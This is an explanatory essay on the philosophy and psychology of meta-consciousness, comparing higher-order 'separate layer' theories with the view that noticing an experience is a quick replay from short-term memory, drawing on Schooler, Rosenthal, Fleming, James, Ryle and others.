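# Meta-consciousness: a separate layer of awareness, or rapid replay of recent experience in short-term memory?

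## What is meta-consciousness, and what exactly is in dispute?

Meta-consciousness, or meta-awareness, is explicit awareness of what one is experiencing. The usual example is a reader whose eyes keep moving down the page while they think about a holiday, and who notices this only half a page later. The thoughts were conscious all along, in the ordinary sense that the reader was having them and can usually say what they were about, but the reader was not explicitly aware of having them until that moment.

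Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what this noticing is. On the separate-layer view, it needs a separate mental state or mechanism that represents the experience. On the replay view, it is attention to very recent experience that is still in short-term memory, with no further layer. On a third view, the inner-awareness view, every experience already includes some awareness of itself before anyone reflects on it.

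### Schooler's three levels

Much of the vocabulary comes from the psychologist Jonathan Schooler, who in 2002 divided mental processes into non-conscious, conscious and meta-conscious ones. Schooler, Mrazek and colleagues (2015) explain the division with everyday cases in *Minding the Mind*. A non-conscious process affects behaviour without being experienced. For example, readers look longer at some words than others, depending on the words' length and frequency, without being aware of it. A conscious state is experienced, whether or not the person takes note of it. People who dream of flying, for instance, rarely stop to find it odd. Similarly, someone may suddenly notice the hum of a fan and have a strong impression of having heard it for some time. A meta-conscious state is an experience that the person has also characterised to themselves, as people do when an experimenter asks how happy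 they feel right now.

Schooler defines meta-consciousness as the intermittent, explicit re-representation of the contents of consciousness. Re-representing an experience means forming a new description of it that "interprets, describes, or otherwise characterizes the state of one's mind". *A primer on meta-awareness of mind wandering in schizotypy and schizophrenia* (2025) still uses this definition.

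Schooler expects two kinds of mismatch between an experience and a person's description of it, because the description can come late or be wrong. In a temporal dissociation, a person has an experience but for a while doesn't notice having it. Examples are the reader whose mind wanders and someone who is sullen all morning until a colleague remarks on it. In a translation dissociation, the person notices the experience but describes it incorrectly. This is most likely when people put something non-verbal into words, or when the experience was ambiguous.

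Schooler's other remarks make it doubtful that the word "re-representation" supports the separate-layer view. Schooler and colleagues see a profound difference in quality between unconscious and conscious states, but they describe the difference between conscious and meta-conscious states as "simply one of content". For Schooler, meta-consciousness is just consciousness turned onto itself. As the *primer on meta-awareness of mind wandering in schizotypy and schizophrenia* points out, he also allows it to occur either at nearly the same time as the experience or afterwards. The replay view can easily explain noticing afterwards, but it has trouble with noticing at the same time, unless "nearly" covers a short delay. Because the definition allows both timings, it identifies what needs explaining without settling how to explain it.

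In *Reflections on section 3*, a reply to a commentary by Gottschling, Schooler does not commit himself to David Rosenthal's theory that a mental state becomes conscious through a further state about it, which may itself be unconscious. But he has no objection to such further states, and he is comfortable with the idea that meta-awareness is a third-order state above them. His only condition is that the states that produce ordinary experience must not themselves feel like reflection on it.

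He and his co-authors are stricter on one point, holding that deliberate attention alone does not make someone meta-conscious. A reader concentrating on a difficult paragraph is attending to the paragraph, but meta-consciousness requires attention to the content of the experience itself. This matters for the replay view because recalling an imagined beach is not the same as noticing that one was daydreaming about a beach.

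### Some neighbouring concepts

Short-term memory is the store that keeps a little information available for seconds after it arrives. Working memory is this store plus the processes that use it, as when someone keeps digits in mind while adding them. According to the working memory entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, working memory holds information for seconds or at most a few minutes, typically holds three or four items, and rapidly loses whatever people stop attending to. If people notice an experience by replaying it from short-term memory, these limits determine how much of it they can notice, and how late. Researchers still disagree about whether short-term memory is a separate system. Baddeley and Hitch proposed in 1974 that an attentional "central executive" works with a short-term buffer, while some rival models treat short-term memory as the currently active part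 of long-term memory.

Attention is the selection of some information for further processing at the expense of the rest. People can attend to things in memory as well as things in view, and the entry on attention in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a standard experiment that shows this. Participants see an array of coloured circles. After the array disappears, an arrow called a retro-cue points to where one of the circles had been. A test array then appears, and participants are better at judging whether a colour has changed if the arrow was valid, meaning that it pointed to the circle being tested. In this experiment people attend to a remembered circle, but the replay view requires them to attend to a remembered experience of a circle, which may or may not be the same thing.

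Introspection means forming a judgment about one's own mental state from the inside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), nearly all philosophers agree that, at minimum, the judgment must concern a mind, only one's own mind, and what is going on in it now or within a narrow window around now. Someone who remembers thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk is not introspecting those thoughts, though they may be introspecting a vivid memory of them. Philosophers agree on little else, and dispute whether introspection has to detect a state that already exists, whether it takes special effort, and whether it involves attention at all.

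Metacognition is monitoring or judging one's own mental performance, such as feeling that a name is on the tip of one's tongue. It can occur without meta-consciousness. The metacognition entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions a study in which 20-month-old children, who do not yet talk about their mental states, turned to a caregiver for help selectively, when they could not remember where a toy was. Whether the toddlers were representing their own ignorance or only responding to a feeling of uncertainty is still disputed. The encyclopedia's introspection entry treats introspection as the explicit part of metacognitive monitoring, which is a useful way to distinguish the two terms.

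Global workspace theory is a theory of experience in general. In *Consciousness*, Sergent and de Vignemont (2026) summarise it as the view that information becomes conscious when it is available across the brain to processes such as attention, decision-making and the control of action. They add that it is unclear how the theory, at least in its original form, explains why experience feels like anything. The theory seems to need no special stage for noticing an experience. The thought "my mind was wandering" would become conscious by being broadcast widely across the brain, just as the daydream was. This would not explain how the thought arose.

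### Three things "a distinct layer" can mean

People who say that noticing an experience requires a further layer may mean distinct content, a distinct mechanism or a distinct kind of awareness. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Distinct content is the weakest reading of "layer". On this reading, noticing is a higher-order state, meaning a mental state about another mental state. In *There Is an ‘Unconscious,’ but It May Well Be Conscious*, Kastrup (2017) argues that to have introspective access to an experience *X*, a person also needs conscious knowledge *N* of *X*. *N* is a separate experience, since *X* can occur without it and *N* can misdescribe *X*. A defender of replay can grant most of this, because a reader who thinks "my mind was wandering" is having a thought about a mental state, however that thought came about. If "layer" meant no more than this, the separate-layer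 view would be nearly trivial for explicit noticing.

A much stronger claim is that people have a distinct mechanism for monitoring experience, a process or brain system that is more than the attention and memory they use for everything else. Nelson and Narens's 1992 model of metacognition is roughly of this kind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as having an "object level", where the thinking happens, and a "meta level", which contains a running model of the object level, receives feedback from it and sends commands back.

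Having thoughts about one's own mental states is different from having a special mechanism for monitoring or regulating them, and either can occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the psychologist Alison Gopnik's proposal that people work out many of their own beliefs and desires with the same "theory of mind" that they apply to everyone else. On that account, people have plenty of thoughts about their own mental states, but no mechanism exists only to produce them. Conversely, a feedback loop can adjust how hard someone works at a problem without producing any thought about a mental state.

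The idea of a distinct kind of awareness is harder to define. In *Mindful meta-awareness*, Dunne, Thompson and Schooler (2019) use the example of watching a film. A viewer can be so absorbed that they stop noticing the theatre, or can watch the same film while remaining aware of sitting in the theatre. Neither case requires the thought "I am in a theatre". They propose that some styles of meditation cultivate a similar awareness of one's own mind. This awareness is sustained, whereas Schooler's original meta-awareness was intermittent. It is also non-propositional, meaning that it is not a judgment that something is so. Schooler had already suggested a similar idea, called "experiential monitoring", in *Reflections on section 3*. People sometimes report that they knew all along that their minds were wandering, without ever explicitly thinking so.

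If this kind of awareness exists, replay looks like a poor description of it, since the person never stops to look back. So far, there is little support for it. Dunne and colleagues draw mainly on the Tibetan Mahamudra tradition of meditation, and they grant that theoretical claims and meditation instructions do not establish that the concept is useful. They predict that suppressing inner speech would disrupt explicit judgments about one's own mind but have little effect on the sustained kind of awareness.

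### Four claims inside the replay view

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave a compact version of the replay view in *Momentary Mental State*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*. When people try to think about their most recent thoughts, he writes, "we examine our recent memories," and he warns that examining them tends to change them. In full, the replay view makes four claims.

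- The just-past claim: what a person notices is an experience from a moment ago, even when it seems to be the present one.
- The attention claim: the person notices it by attending to something still in short-term memory.
- The no-extra-mechanism claim: ordinary attention and memory are enough, and no mechanism exists specially for reflection.
- The speed claim: the look back is so quick that noticing seems simultaneous with the experience.

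("Replay" here describes what the person does. Neuroscientists also speak of neural replay, the reactivation of brain activity patterns from recent events. The four claims do not say that noticing works by that particular process.)

It is possible to accept some of these four claims without accepting the others. The just-past claim is the easiest to share. Many philosophers think of introspection as detecting a mental state, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that detection naturally takes a little time, which suggests that the state is already slightly past when the judgment is made. Someone who believes in a dedicated inner detector can therefore accept the just-past claim and reject the no-extra-mechanism claim. So finding a delay between experience and noticing would do little to favour replay over a separate layer.

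The just-past claim is also disputed. On some accounts, a judgment about one's own mind creates or contains the state it is about. For example, a person who silently says to themselves "I am saying this silently" makes the statement true by saying it, and has no earlier state to look back at. Defenders of the inner-awareness view reject the just-past claim too, at least for the awareness they think comes with every experience, though they may well agree that no extra mechanism exists.

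The attention claim is also separable. Schooler and colleagues give attention a central part in meta-consciousness without saying that its target must be a memory. In Gopnik's account, by contrast, people may use no special mechanism when they infer their beliefs from evidence about themselves, but such inference differs from attending to a stored experience.

Replay does not obviously have to be rapid to explain the case of the reader whose mind wandered. "I was miles away" is in the past tense, and the discovery feels like it is about the past few moments. Speed matters for cases that feel simultaneous, as when someone listening to music notices that they are enjoying it now. A theorist could accept replay for the reader but doubt it for the listener, in which case replay would explain only part of meta-consciousness.

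### Why the answer matters

The question matters partly because scientists mostly learn what people experience by asking them, and people can report only what they notice. Kastrup argues from this that what psychologists call unconscious states may be states that people experience without noticing. He calls a mental process conscious if there is anything it is like to have it. To report an experience *X*, a person also needs the knowledge *N*, so someone who has *X* without *N* will give the same report as someone who has no experience at all. Much of the evidence for unconscious mental processes consists of missing reports, which can't be used to distinguish these two cases.

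Kastrup uses breathing as an example. Most people reading about breath can now feel air moving through their nostrils. Kastrup thinks they were clearly already experiencing the sensation, and that the mention of breath only made them aware that they were. But the example doesn't rule out the possibility that attention brought the sensation into experience. Dreams are a better example for him, because hardly anyone doubts that people experience their dreams, even though dreamers rarely reflect on them.

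He then applies the argument to blindsight, in which patients with damage to the primary visual cortex can discriminate objects that they report not seeing. He suggests that they may see the objects without knowing it. He cites studies that link conscious perception with back-and-forth signalling between brain regions, and he interprets this signalling as *X* triggering *N* and *N* in turn evoking *X*. He calls this evidence circumstantial, and there is another way to interpret it. On the local recurrency hypothesis, which Sergent and de Vignemont describe, recurrent loops among sensory areas accompany conscious perception itself and do not depend on higher-order processes.

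Kastrup's larger conclusion is that all mental processes may be conscious, and that consciousness may be fundamental and not a product of particular brain functions. The argument from missing reports does not establish this, because it shows only that a person who reports no experience may still have had one. Schooler and colleagues accept this ambiguity. They note that it may be hard to tell a patient under complete anaesthesia from one who feels the surgeon's knife, cannot move, and afterwards forgets. Even so, they count blindsight as genuinely unconscious processing, and they think researchers can make progress on the ambiguous cases, for instance by questioning people at unpredictable moments to catch experiences they had not yet noticed.

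How well that method can work depends on what noticing is. If noticing is replay, people should be able to report an unnoticed experience if they are asked while it is still in short-term memory. If noticing needs a separate mechanism, that mechanism could fail while the experience was vivid and the memory of it fresh. People might then report having experienced nothing, even if asked promptly.

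## How would a separate layer work?

The best-known theory of a separate layer is the higher-order thought theory, which the philosopher David Rosenthal has defended since the 1980s. It is mainly a theory of what makes any mental state conscious, and its account of noticing follows from that. In this theory, one higher-order state turns an unconscious perception into an experience, and another has to occur before the person notices the experience.

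### Rosenthal's three levels

Rosenthal starts from the principle that a mental state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it (the transitivity principle). In *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2026), Rosenthal presents this as common sense and thinks a theory should explain what that awareness is. The principle can look circular, since it explains consciousness in terms of awareness. In *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (2008), Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that a person can be aware of something through a state that is not conscious. In subliminal perception, for instance, people respond to things they do not consciously see, so they must be aware of them in some sense.

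Rosenthal thinks this awareness is a thought. In *Two Kinds of Introspection*, Giustina and Kriegel reconstruct his reasons using someone who wants pistachio gelato. The person's awareness of wanting gelato can't be another desire, because people are often aware of states they would rather not be in. It isn't a perception either, because no sense organ detects desires. And it is distinct from the desire, because wanting gelato and asserting to oneself "I want gelato" differ in both content and attitude. Rosenthal adds that the thought must not seem to the person to come from an inference. For example, a patient who accepts a psychiatrist's argument that they hate their boss may know about the hatred without consciously feeling it.

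The thought does not alter the desire. Giustina and Kriegel compare this to a man becoming an uncle when his sister has a child, even if nothing in him changes. They stress this because Rosenthal wants to explain consciousness as a combination of states that are not conscious on their own. If the thought worked by changing the desire, then consciousness would be that change, and the thought would only cause it.

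The theory's three levels are easiest to follow in an example. Suppose a driver who is deep in conversation comes to a red light.

1. The driver's visual system registers red, and the driver brakes. This is a first-order state, and so far it is unconscious.
2. The driver also has the thought "I am seeing red." The driver now consciously sees red. The thought itself is usually unconscious, so the driver is occupied with the light and not with their own mind.
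3. The driver notices that they are seeing red. For this to happen, the thought "I am seeing red" must become conscious. By the transitivity principle, that takes a further thought, roughly "I think that I am seeing red," which is usually unconscious too.

| State | Seeing red unconsciously | Consciously seeing red | Noticing that one sees red |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order: red | Unconscious | Conscious | Conscious |
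| Second-order: "I am seeing red" | Absent | Unconscious | Conscious |
| Third-order: "I think that I am seeing red" | Absent | Absent | Unconscious |

Meta-consciousness occurs only in the last column, one level above the layer that makes ordinary experience conscious. On Rosenthal's theory, every experience comes with a thought about it, even when the person is not reflecting. Many people would call that thought "meta," so the difference between the two levels is easy to miss.

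The claims about the two levels need separate support. Someone who rejects Rosenthal's account of experience, such as a global workspace theorist, can still agree that noticing involves a conscious thought about a mental state. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, Rosenthal has used this agreement to argue for his account of experience. If an unconscious state comes with no higher-order thought, and an introspected state comes with a conscious one, then it makes sense that an ordinary experience, which lies between them, comes with an unconscious higher-order thought. This argument is suggestive at best, since ordinary experience could differ from unconscious perception in some other way, such as being more widely available in the brain.

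The first column is also open to dispute. The example adapts one by the philosopher David Armstrong, who pointed out that drivers sometimes "come to" after a stretch of road they do not remember seeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (Carruthers and Gennaro 2026) allows that such drivers may have experienced the road and instantly forgotten it. Higher-order theorists therefore rely more on blindsight, because it is harder to believe that blindsight patients have visual experiences.

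The three states in the last column exist at the same time, so the theory doesn't require that people notice only experiences that have just passed. It does allow for a delay, and Rosenthal and Weisberg cite experiments by Benjamin Libet and Patrick Haggard as evidence that people become conscious of their mental states slightly after those states occur.

A bigger gap is that the three levels describe what noticing is but not what triggers it. If Rosenthal is right, a reader whose mind has wandered for half a page had the second-order thought all along. The theory doesn't explain why the third-order thought came at the bottom of the page rather than at the top.

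Renero and Brown (2022) are sympathetic to higher-order theories, but in *A HOROR Theory for Introspective Consciousness* they doubt that noticing an experience needs a third level. They object that consciously thinking "I am seeing red" is not the same as being aware of one's experience of red. They propose instead that ordinary experience and introspection both represent one's own mental states, but with different contents. Someone who looks at a tomato experiences redness as belonging to the tomato, and someone who introspects is also aware of it as belonging to their visual experience. Schooler similarly remarks that conscious and meta-conscious states differ only in content. Renero and Brown also define introspection as covering "current and recently past" mental states, so it could involve memory.

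Giustina and Kriegel instead object that noticing does not have to be a thought. They imagine Sacha, who has never tasted anything until a cure for a rare condition lets him try pistachio gelato. He can attend to the taste but cannot classify it, because he has no earlier taste to compare it with. They call this kind of attention "primitive introspection" and think it also happens when people contemplate an experience without judging it. Rosenthal and Weisberg have argued elsewhere that people can think about very fine differences in experience by comparison, as when they think of one shade as slightly darker than another. Sacha could not do this with his first taste. But it is not obvious that attending to a new taste counts as noticing the experience rather than the gelato.

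### Inner sense, attention and short-term memory

Armstrong, and later William Lycan, held that the higher-order state is more like a perception than a thought. On this inner-sense theory, the brain has something like scanners that monitor its own perceptions, much as the eyes and ears monitor the world. One advantage of the theory is that an inner perception could capture fine detail more easily than a thought, since people can distinguish far more shades of red than they have concepts for.

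But each outer sense has its own kind of sensation, and inner sense doesn't seem to have one. People who concentrate on their experience of a red rose only notice more of the rose's redness. An inner sense should also malfunction sometimes, as the other senses do. A person might then judge that a rose is red while also judging that it seems orange, without thinking anything is wrong with the light or their eyes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this apparently never happens. The philosopher Peter Carruthers added that a scanner able to represent visual experience in full detail would have to be nearly as complex as the visual system, and that nobody has a good explanation of why it would have evolved.

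Lycan conceded that inner sense has no sensations of its own, but argued that it resembles perception in its use of attention. He described consciousness as the working of "internal attention mechanisms" aimed at lower-order mental states. In an explanation quoted on a University of Hong Kong course page, he said these mechanisms relay and coordinate information about what is going on in the mind. Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that people can also focus attention on something by thinking about it, so the role of attention does not show that inner sense is more like perception than thought.

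Lycan later gave up the theory, for a reason that matters to the replay view. In 2001 he had argued that a conscious state is one the person is aware of, that being aware of something means representing it, and that a conscious state must therefore be represented by another of the person's mental states. In 2014, he and Wesley Sauret rejected the claim that being aware of something means representing it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they concluded that attention makes people aware of their mental states, and that it selects a state without representing it. They cited Jesse Prinz, who holds that attention connects first-order states with working memory.

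This makes Lycan's view very similar to the replay view. Both rely on attention and short-term memory, and neither requires an extra state that represents the experience. The main difference is that Sauret and Lycan try to explain how a mental state becomes conscious at all, while the replay view starts from the fact that people have experiences and is meant to explain how they notice them. Sauret and Lycan's account also works if attention reaches the state while it is still going on, whereas replay is always of something that has just happened.

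Carruthers's own higher-order theory gave short-term memory an even more explicit role. He worried that Rosenthal's theory seems to require too many thoughts. Someone looking down on a city from a tower block appears to experience trees, roads, buildings, moving cars and the colours of the sky all at once, and it is hard to believe that the brain produces a separate thought about each. Carruthers proposed that a perception is conscious if it is merely available to cause such a thought. Perceptions become available by entering a "special short-term buffer memory store", which the system that people use to understand minds can draw on.

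Rosenthal objects that being disposed to have a thought about something doesn't make a person aware of it. An example from Daniel Dennett suggests a reply. Most people are in some sense aware that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, without ever having thought about it. But people are "aware" in this sense of countless facts that aren't part of their experience, so this kind of awareness does little to explain experience.

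Carruthers's proposal looks better as an account of noticing. The person would experience whatever was in the buffer, and would notice an experience when something in the buffer actually caused a thought about it. This is nearly a replay theory, except that the thought comes from a system with concepts such as *seeing* and *experience*, and rereading the buffer would not supply those concepts. Carruthers no longer holds any higher-order theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote, he now explains experience in first-order terms, though he still prefers his old theory to Rosenthal's.

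The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who still holds a higher-order theory, also relies on working memory. A review of his book *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human* quotes his view that higher-order consciousness "depends on sustained activity in a working memory mental model". So a role for short-term memory can't by itself decide between the separate-layer and replay views. The two views differ on whether anything must represent the experience *as* an experience.

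### What the layer might compute

Philosophers' versions of the theory say little about how a brain would produce higher-order states. Stephen Fleming, a neuroscientist at University College London, has proposed a mathematical model of one part of the problem, namely how people decide whether to report that they were aware of something. The model in Fleming (2019), in *Awareness as Inference in a Higher-Order State Space*, has three parts:

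- *X*, the sensory input, which is noisy.
- *W*, the perceptual state, meaning what the input is a perception of. One of its possible values is "nothing."
- *A*, the awareness state, which is either "present" or "absent." It carries no information about what is present.

The awareness state sits above the perceptual states. If *A* is "absent," then *W* can only be "nothing," but if *A* is "present," *W* can be any of a large number of things. The brain receives only the input *x* and has to work backwards using Bayes' rule:

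P(*A* | *x*) ∝ P(*A*) × Σ P(*W* | *A*) × P(*x* | *W*)

The sum runs over all the perceptual states. The probability that something is present depends on how likely that was beforehand and on how well the perceptual states grouped under "present" together explain the input.

Suppose a screen shows a faint red patch, a faint green patch or nothing. (Fleming's simulations use tilted patterns, but the arithmetic is the same.) The input is two numbers, the strengths of the red and green signals. A red patch produces (2, 1) on average, a green patch (1, 2) and a blank screen (1, 1), and each number has random noise with a variance of 1. Before the input arrives, "present" and "absent" are equally likely, and a patch is equally likely to be red or green.

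Now suppose the input is (3, 1). With this kind of noise, the likelihood of an input is proportional to e^(−*d*²/2), where *d* is its distance from the average. The squared distances are 1 from red, 5 from green and 4 from blank, which gives likelihoods of 0.607, 0.082 and 0.135. So:

- Present: 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.607 + 0.5 × 0.082) = 0.172
- Absent: 0.5 × 0.135 = 0.068

The probability that something is present is 0.172 / (0.172 + 0.068), or about 72%. The table compares this with a second input, (2, 0), in which both signals are weaker by the same amount.

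| | Input (3, 1) | Input (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood if red | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| Likelihood if green | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Likelihood if blank | 0.135 | 0.368 |
| Probability that something is present | 72% | 48% |
| Probability of red, given a forced choice of red or green | 88% | 88% |

With the second input, "no" is a slightly better answer than "yes" to "Did you see anything?", yet a forced guess about the colour is as reliable as before. This is a mild version of what happens in blindsight, and it shows how judgments of awareness can change without judgments about what is there becoming less accurate.

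But the arithmetic does not show that the brain has a separate awareness state. A model with no upper level, in which "blank" is one of three options and has a prior probability of 50%, would give the same percentages. Fleming bases his case for the upper level on other predictions, including one about "global ignition," a burst of activity across much of the brain that often accompanies reports of seeing something. Because "present" covers many perceptual states and "absent" covers almost none, concluding that something is present requires a much larger revision of beliefs at the perceptual level than concluding that nothing is. Fleming suggests that ignition reflects this larger revision. At the level of the awareness state, the two conclusions should require revisions of similar size, and he cites some prefrontal recordings that fit this prediction.

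It is also debatable whether the awareness state is higher-order in Rosenthal's sense. "Something is present" sounds like a judgment about the screen, whereas a higher-order state would be about the person, as in "I am seeing something." Fleming thinks the state represents whether the perceptual levels have any content, and he supports this with a thought experiment. Two people are in a dark room, one with eyes open and one with eyes closed, and they happen to have identical activity in their early visual areas. Both are told that there may have been a faint flash. The person with closed eyes can be sure of not having seen it, so judgments of awareness must use information about the state of one's own senses as well as the visual signal.

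Fleming uses a related argument, from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, against the idea that broadcasting information is enough. A system that broadcasts information about an apple can answer questions about the apple, but it can't answer "Are you aware of the apple?" because the information includes nothing about awareness. The replay view has a similar problem, since attending to a remembered apple does not by itself produce the thought "I saw an apple."

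Fleming's main claim is only about reports, so the awareness state could be the mechanism for noticing. He also mentions a stronger reading, in which experience itself depends on the awareness state. In that case, the awareness state would serve as Rosenthal's second level, and noticing would still need an explanation.

Hakwan Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring is about experience itself. It proposes a monitor that distinguishes sensory activity that reflects the world from other activity, such as mental imagery or hallucination. Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, in *Learning to Be Conscious*, add that a monitor can do this only if it has learned what states the sensory system is usually in. Lau considers this monitoring "subpersonal," something the brain does rather than the person. It is unlikely to be the same as noticing. A reader daydreaming about a beach doesn't mistake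 it for a real beach, so the monitor is presumably working properly, yet the reader hasn't noticed the daydream. Rosenthal objects on different grounds. He grants that the brain's implementation of higher-order awareness may resemble an inner sense, as Lau suggests, but thinks an explanation of consciousness has to be in psychological terms.

Cleeremans and colleagues propose that higher-order states arise when the brain learns to redescribe its own activity to itself. If one neuron regularly drives another, the connection affects what the brain does, but other parts of the brain cannot use the fact that the two are connected until a third neuron comes to represent it. On a larger scale, one network learns to deal with the world, and a second network takes the first network's internal states as input and learns to judge them, for example by estimating how likely they are to be correct. Cleeremans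 and colleagues report that their simulations of small networks of this kind reproduce many of the ways in which people's performance fails to match their knowledge of it.

Like Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts, these redescriptions are mostly unconscious, but they can occur anywhere in the brain, need not involve concepts, and can become automatic with practice. They also differ from Schooler's "re-representation," which is explicit and happens only occasionally. Noticing might be a special case, in which the brain recodes an experience in words. Cleeremans and colleagues concede that there is little evidence that the brain learns about itself in the way they propose. They also leave open how independent the second network must be from the first. This is a serious gap in any argument for a separate layer, because a monitor that shares most of its machinery with perception would hardly count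 as one.

### Objections to higher-order thoughts

In Rosenthal's theory, a conscious state needs a thought about it, but the last thought in the series is unconscious and so needs no further thought. This avoids the infinite regress that people often suspect when they first meet the theory. The series stops at the second level in ordinary experience and at the third in noticing. Giustina and Kriegel point out that whether people ever reach a fourth is a question for psychology.

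This reply works, but it means that people can't check for higher-order thoughts by looking inward. Rosenthal accepts this and describes the thoughts as theoretical posits, to be judged by what they explain. He even says that people couldn't use introspection to distinguish an unconscious higher-order thought from a mere disposition to have one.

Another objection is that the theory makes experience too intellectual. To think "I am seeing red," a creature seems to need the concept of seeing, which babies and most animals probably lack. Rosenthal replies that this worry mostly goes away because higher-order thoughts are rarely conscious, but it is unclear why that would help, since an unconscious thought is still made of concepts. Rocco Gennaro has suggested that animals get by with simpler concepts, and points to scrub jays, which return alone to move food they hid while other birds were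 watching. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a simple concept of seeing that amounts to knowing where someone's eyes are pointing isn't a concept of a mental state. Any concept that is would be harder to attribute to most animals.

The objection is much weaker against a higher-order theory of noticing, because few people would mind concluding that cats never notice that they are seeing red. Carruthers's worry about the view from the tower block is also less serious, because nobody notices more than a few of their experiences at a time.

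In 2011, Ned Block published an objection about higher-order thoughts that have no target. If the thought "I am seeing red" is a separate state from seeing red, it could presumably occur when the person is not in any visual state. If the person would then experience red, the first-order state seems to contribute nothing to experience. If they would not, then a higher-order thought isn't enough to produce an experience. Block adds that pain is awful, and that it would be mysterious if merely thinking one was in pain were awful in the same way.

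Rosenthal answers that the person would have the experience, because consciousness is a matter of how one's mental life appears to one. He mentions dental patients who seem to feel pain from the drill even though the relevant nerves are dead, and who stop feeling it once someone explains this to them. He thinks their fear and the vibration make them wrongly believe they are in pain. But their expectations could instead have caused real pain, as in a reverse placebo effect, so the case is weak evidence for his view.

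In 2026 Rosenthal adds that the theory doesn't imply that thoughts without targets ever occur, and that anyone bothered by them could stipulate that they don't. The stipulation would remove the problem cases without explaining why they are impossible. Other higher-order theorists have changed the theory instead. Gennaro requires both states to be present and treats them as parts of one whole, which moves him towards the self-representational theories that belong with the inner-awareness view. Richard Brown, by contrast, holds that experience depends on the higher-order representation alone, whether or not its target exists.

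For a theory of noticing, a thought without a target is a mistake about one's own mind, and it isn't puzzling that such mistakes are possible. Rosenthal's best evidence that they happen is change blindness, in which people fail to notice a large change in something they are looking at. They can be aware of seeing the old version even though their visual system is already registering the new one. Rosenthal takes this as evidence that a higher-order state is misrepresenting a first-order one, and says it is unclear how any other kind of theory could explain it. But people would also find the old version if they were consulting a memory from a moment earlier.

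## How would replay of recent experience do the same job?

The replay view grew out of a reply to Auguste Comte's argument that people cannot observe their own thinking, which William James quotes at length in *The Principles of Psychology*. Comte, a nineteenth-century French philosopher, allowed that people can observe their passions to some extent, because he thought passion and observation depended on different organs. But he thought the same organ both reasons and observes, so a thinker would have to split in two to watch himself reason. He also mocked philosophers' standard advice for observing the mind, which was to shut out every sensation and stop all intellectual work, because this would leave nothing to observe.

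Someone who believes in a separate layer can answer Comte that one part of the brain monitors while another reasons. John Stuart Mill replied instead that people can reason first and observe their reasoning a moment later, while the memory of it is still fresh.

In the passage James quotes, Mill says people know their own reasoning "either at the very time, or by memory the moment after," so he did not think memory was the only way. He also held that people can attend to several things at once, though not as well as to one thing.

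James argued that we cannot know a feeling while we are having it, since it must already be past before we can name or judge it. "No subjective state, whilst present, is its own object," he wrote. He applied this even to remarks like "I feel tired," which seem to describe a present feeling. He argued that the speaker has gone from simply being tired to being in the state of saying that they feel tired, and that saying it has made the fatigue less intense.

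This shows less than James claimed. Naming a feeling may be a different state from having it, and may weaken it, but tiredness can last for hours and doesn't stop when someone mentions it. The remark could describe fatigue the person still feels. James is more convincing about brief experiences, such as a single note or a flash of irritation, which are often over before anyone can put them into words.

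In a later chapter, James described the kind of memory that such a look back would use. He took his main example from the physiologist Sigmund Exner. Someone deep in thought doesn't hear the clock strike, but may be able to count the strokes after it has stopped. Exner also suggested an informal experiment in which one person counts the lines on a printed page as fast as they can while another walks about the room. He reported that the person counting can always say afterwards that the other walked. Exner thought that such impressions vanish within a few seconds unless the person attends to them.

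James called this "primary memory" and distinguished it from ordinary recollection. A recollected event has to be brought back into consciousness, whereas the last stroke of the clock is still there. It belongs to the rear edge of what James called the specious present, the several seconds that people experience directly as now. This makes the look back easy, because the stroke doesn't have to be retrieved. But a person who attends to something still in the experienced present is hardly looking back at all, which makes the just-past claim less clear.

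### From Russell to Minsky

Mill and James had described when people notice their experiences, but the replay view also requires that no special faculty be involved. Bertrand Russell argued for something close to this in *The Analysis of Mind*. He held that mental life consists entirely of sensations and images, which differ more in their causes than in themselves. A thunderclap outside causes the sensation of hearing thunder, whereas an association with some other sensation causes an image of thunder. Russell saw no reason to think that people know about the two in different ways, and concluded that introspection is not a separate kind of knowledge. Images are private, but so are stomach aches, and people don't call it introspection when someone knows that their stomach hurts.

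The psychologist Knight Dunlap concluded that people are never aware of their own awareness. Russell did not, and he objected that Dunlap could not explain how anyone knows that "I am aware of a colour" is true. The strength of Russell's argument depends on his short list of mental ingredients, though, and short-term memory has no special role in the argument.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle used retrospection to explain most of what others attribute to introspection. He argued that if introspection were a kind of inner observation, a man observing himself resolve to get up early would have to attend to both getting up and his own resolving at once. Perhaps people can do that, but there must be a limit to how many things they can attend to, and an act of introspection at that limit would go unobserved.

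Ryle also borrowed an argument from David Hume about states that end when a person tries to inspect them. Nobody can study their own panic calmly, because a calm person is not panicking. Yet people know as much about panic as about their other states of mind, so they must be able to learn about it by looking back. Ryle saw no reason why they couldn't learn about their other states the same way. He thought the phrase "to catch oneself" already implied looking back, since people catch themselves daydreaming shortly after the daydream has begun, just as they catch themselves humming after the first few notes.

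This argument shows that retrospection could be enough, but it doesn't rule out that people also have another method for calmer states. Ryle himself thought retrospection had limits. Someone may remember a twinge vividly and still not know whether it was compassion or guilt.

Minsky argues in *Momentary Mental State* that people have little room for records of their recent thoughts, so new records displace older ones. This would explain why becoming more conscious of one thing makes people less conscious of another. It would also explain why good ideas seem to come from nowhere, because solving a hard problem takes up the short-term memory people would need to record how they solved it. But ideas might also seem to come from nowhere because the brain never records the processes that produce them, however much room it has.

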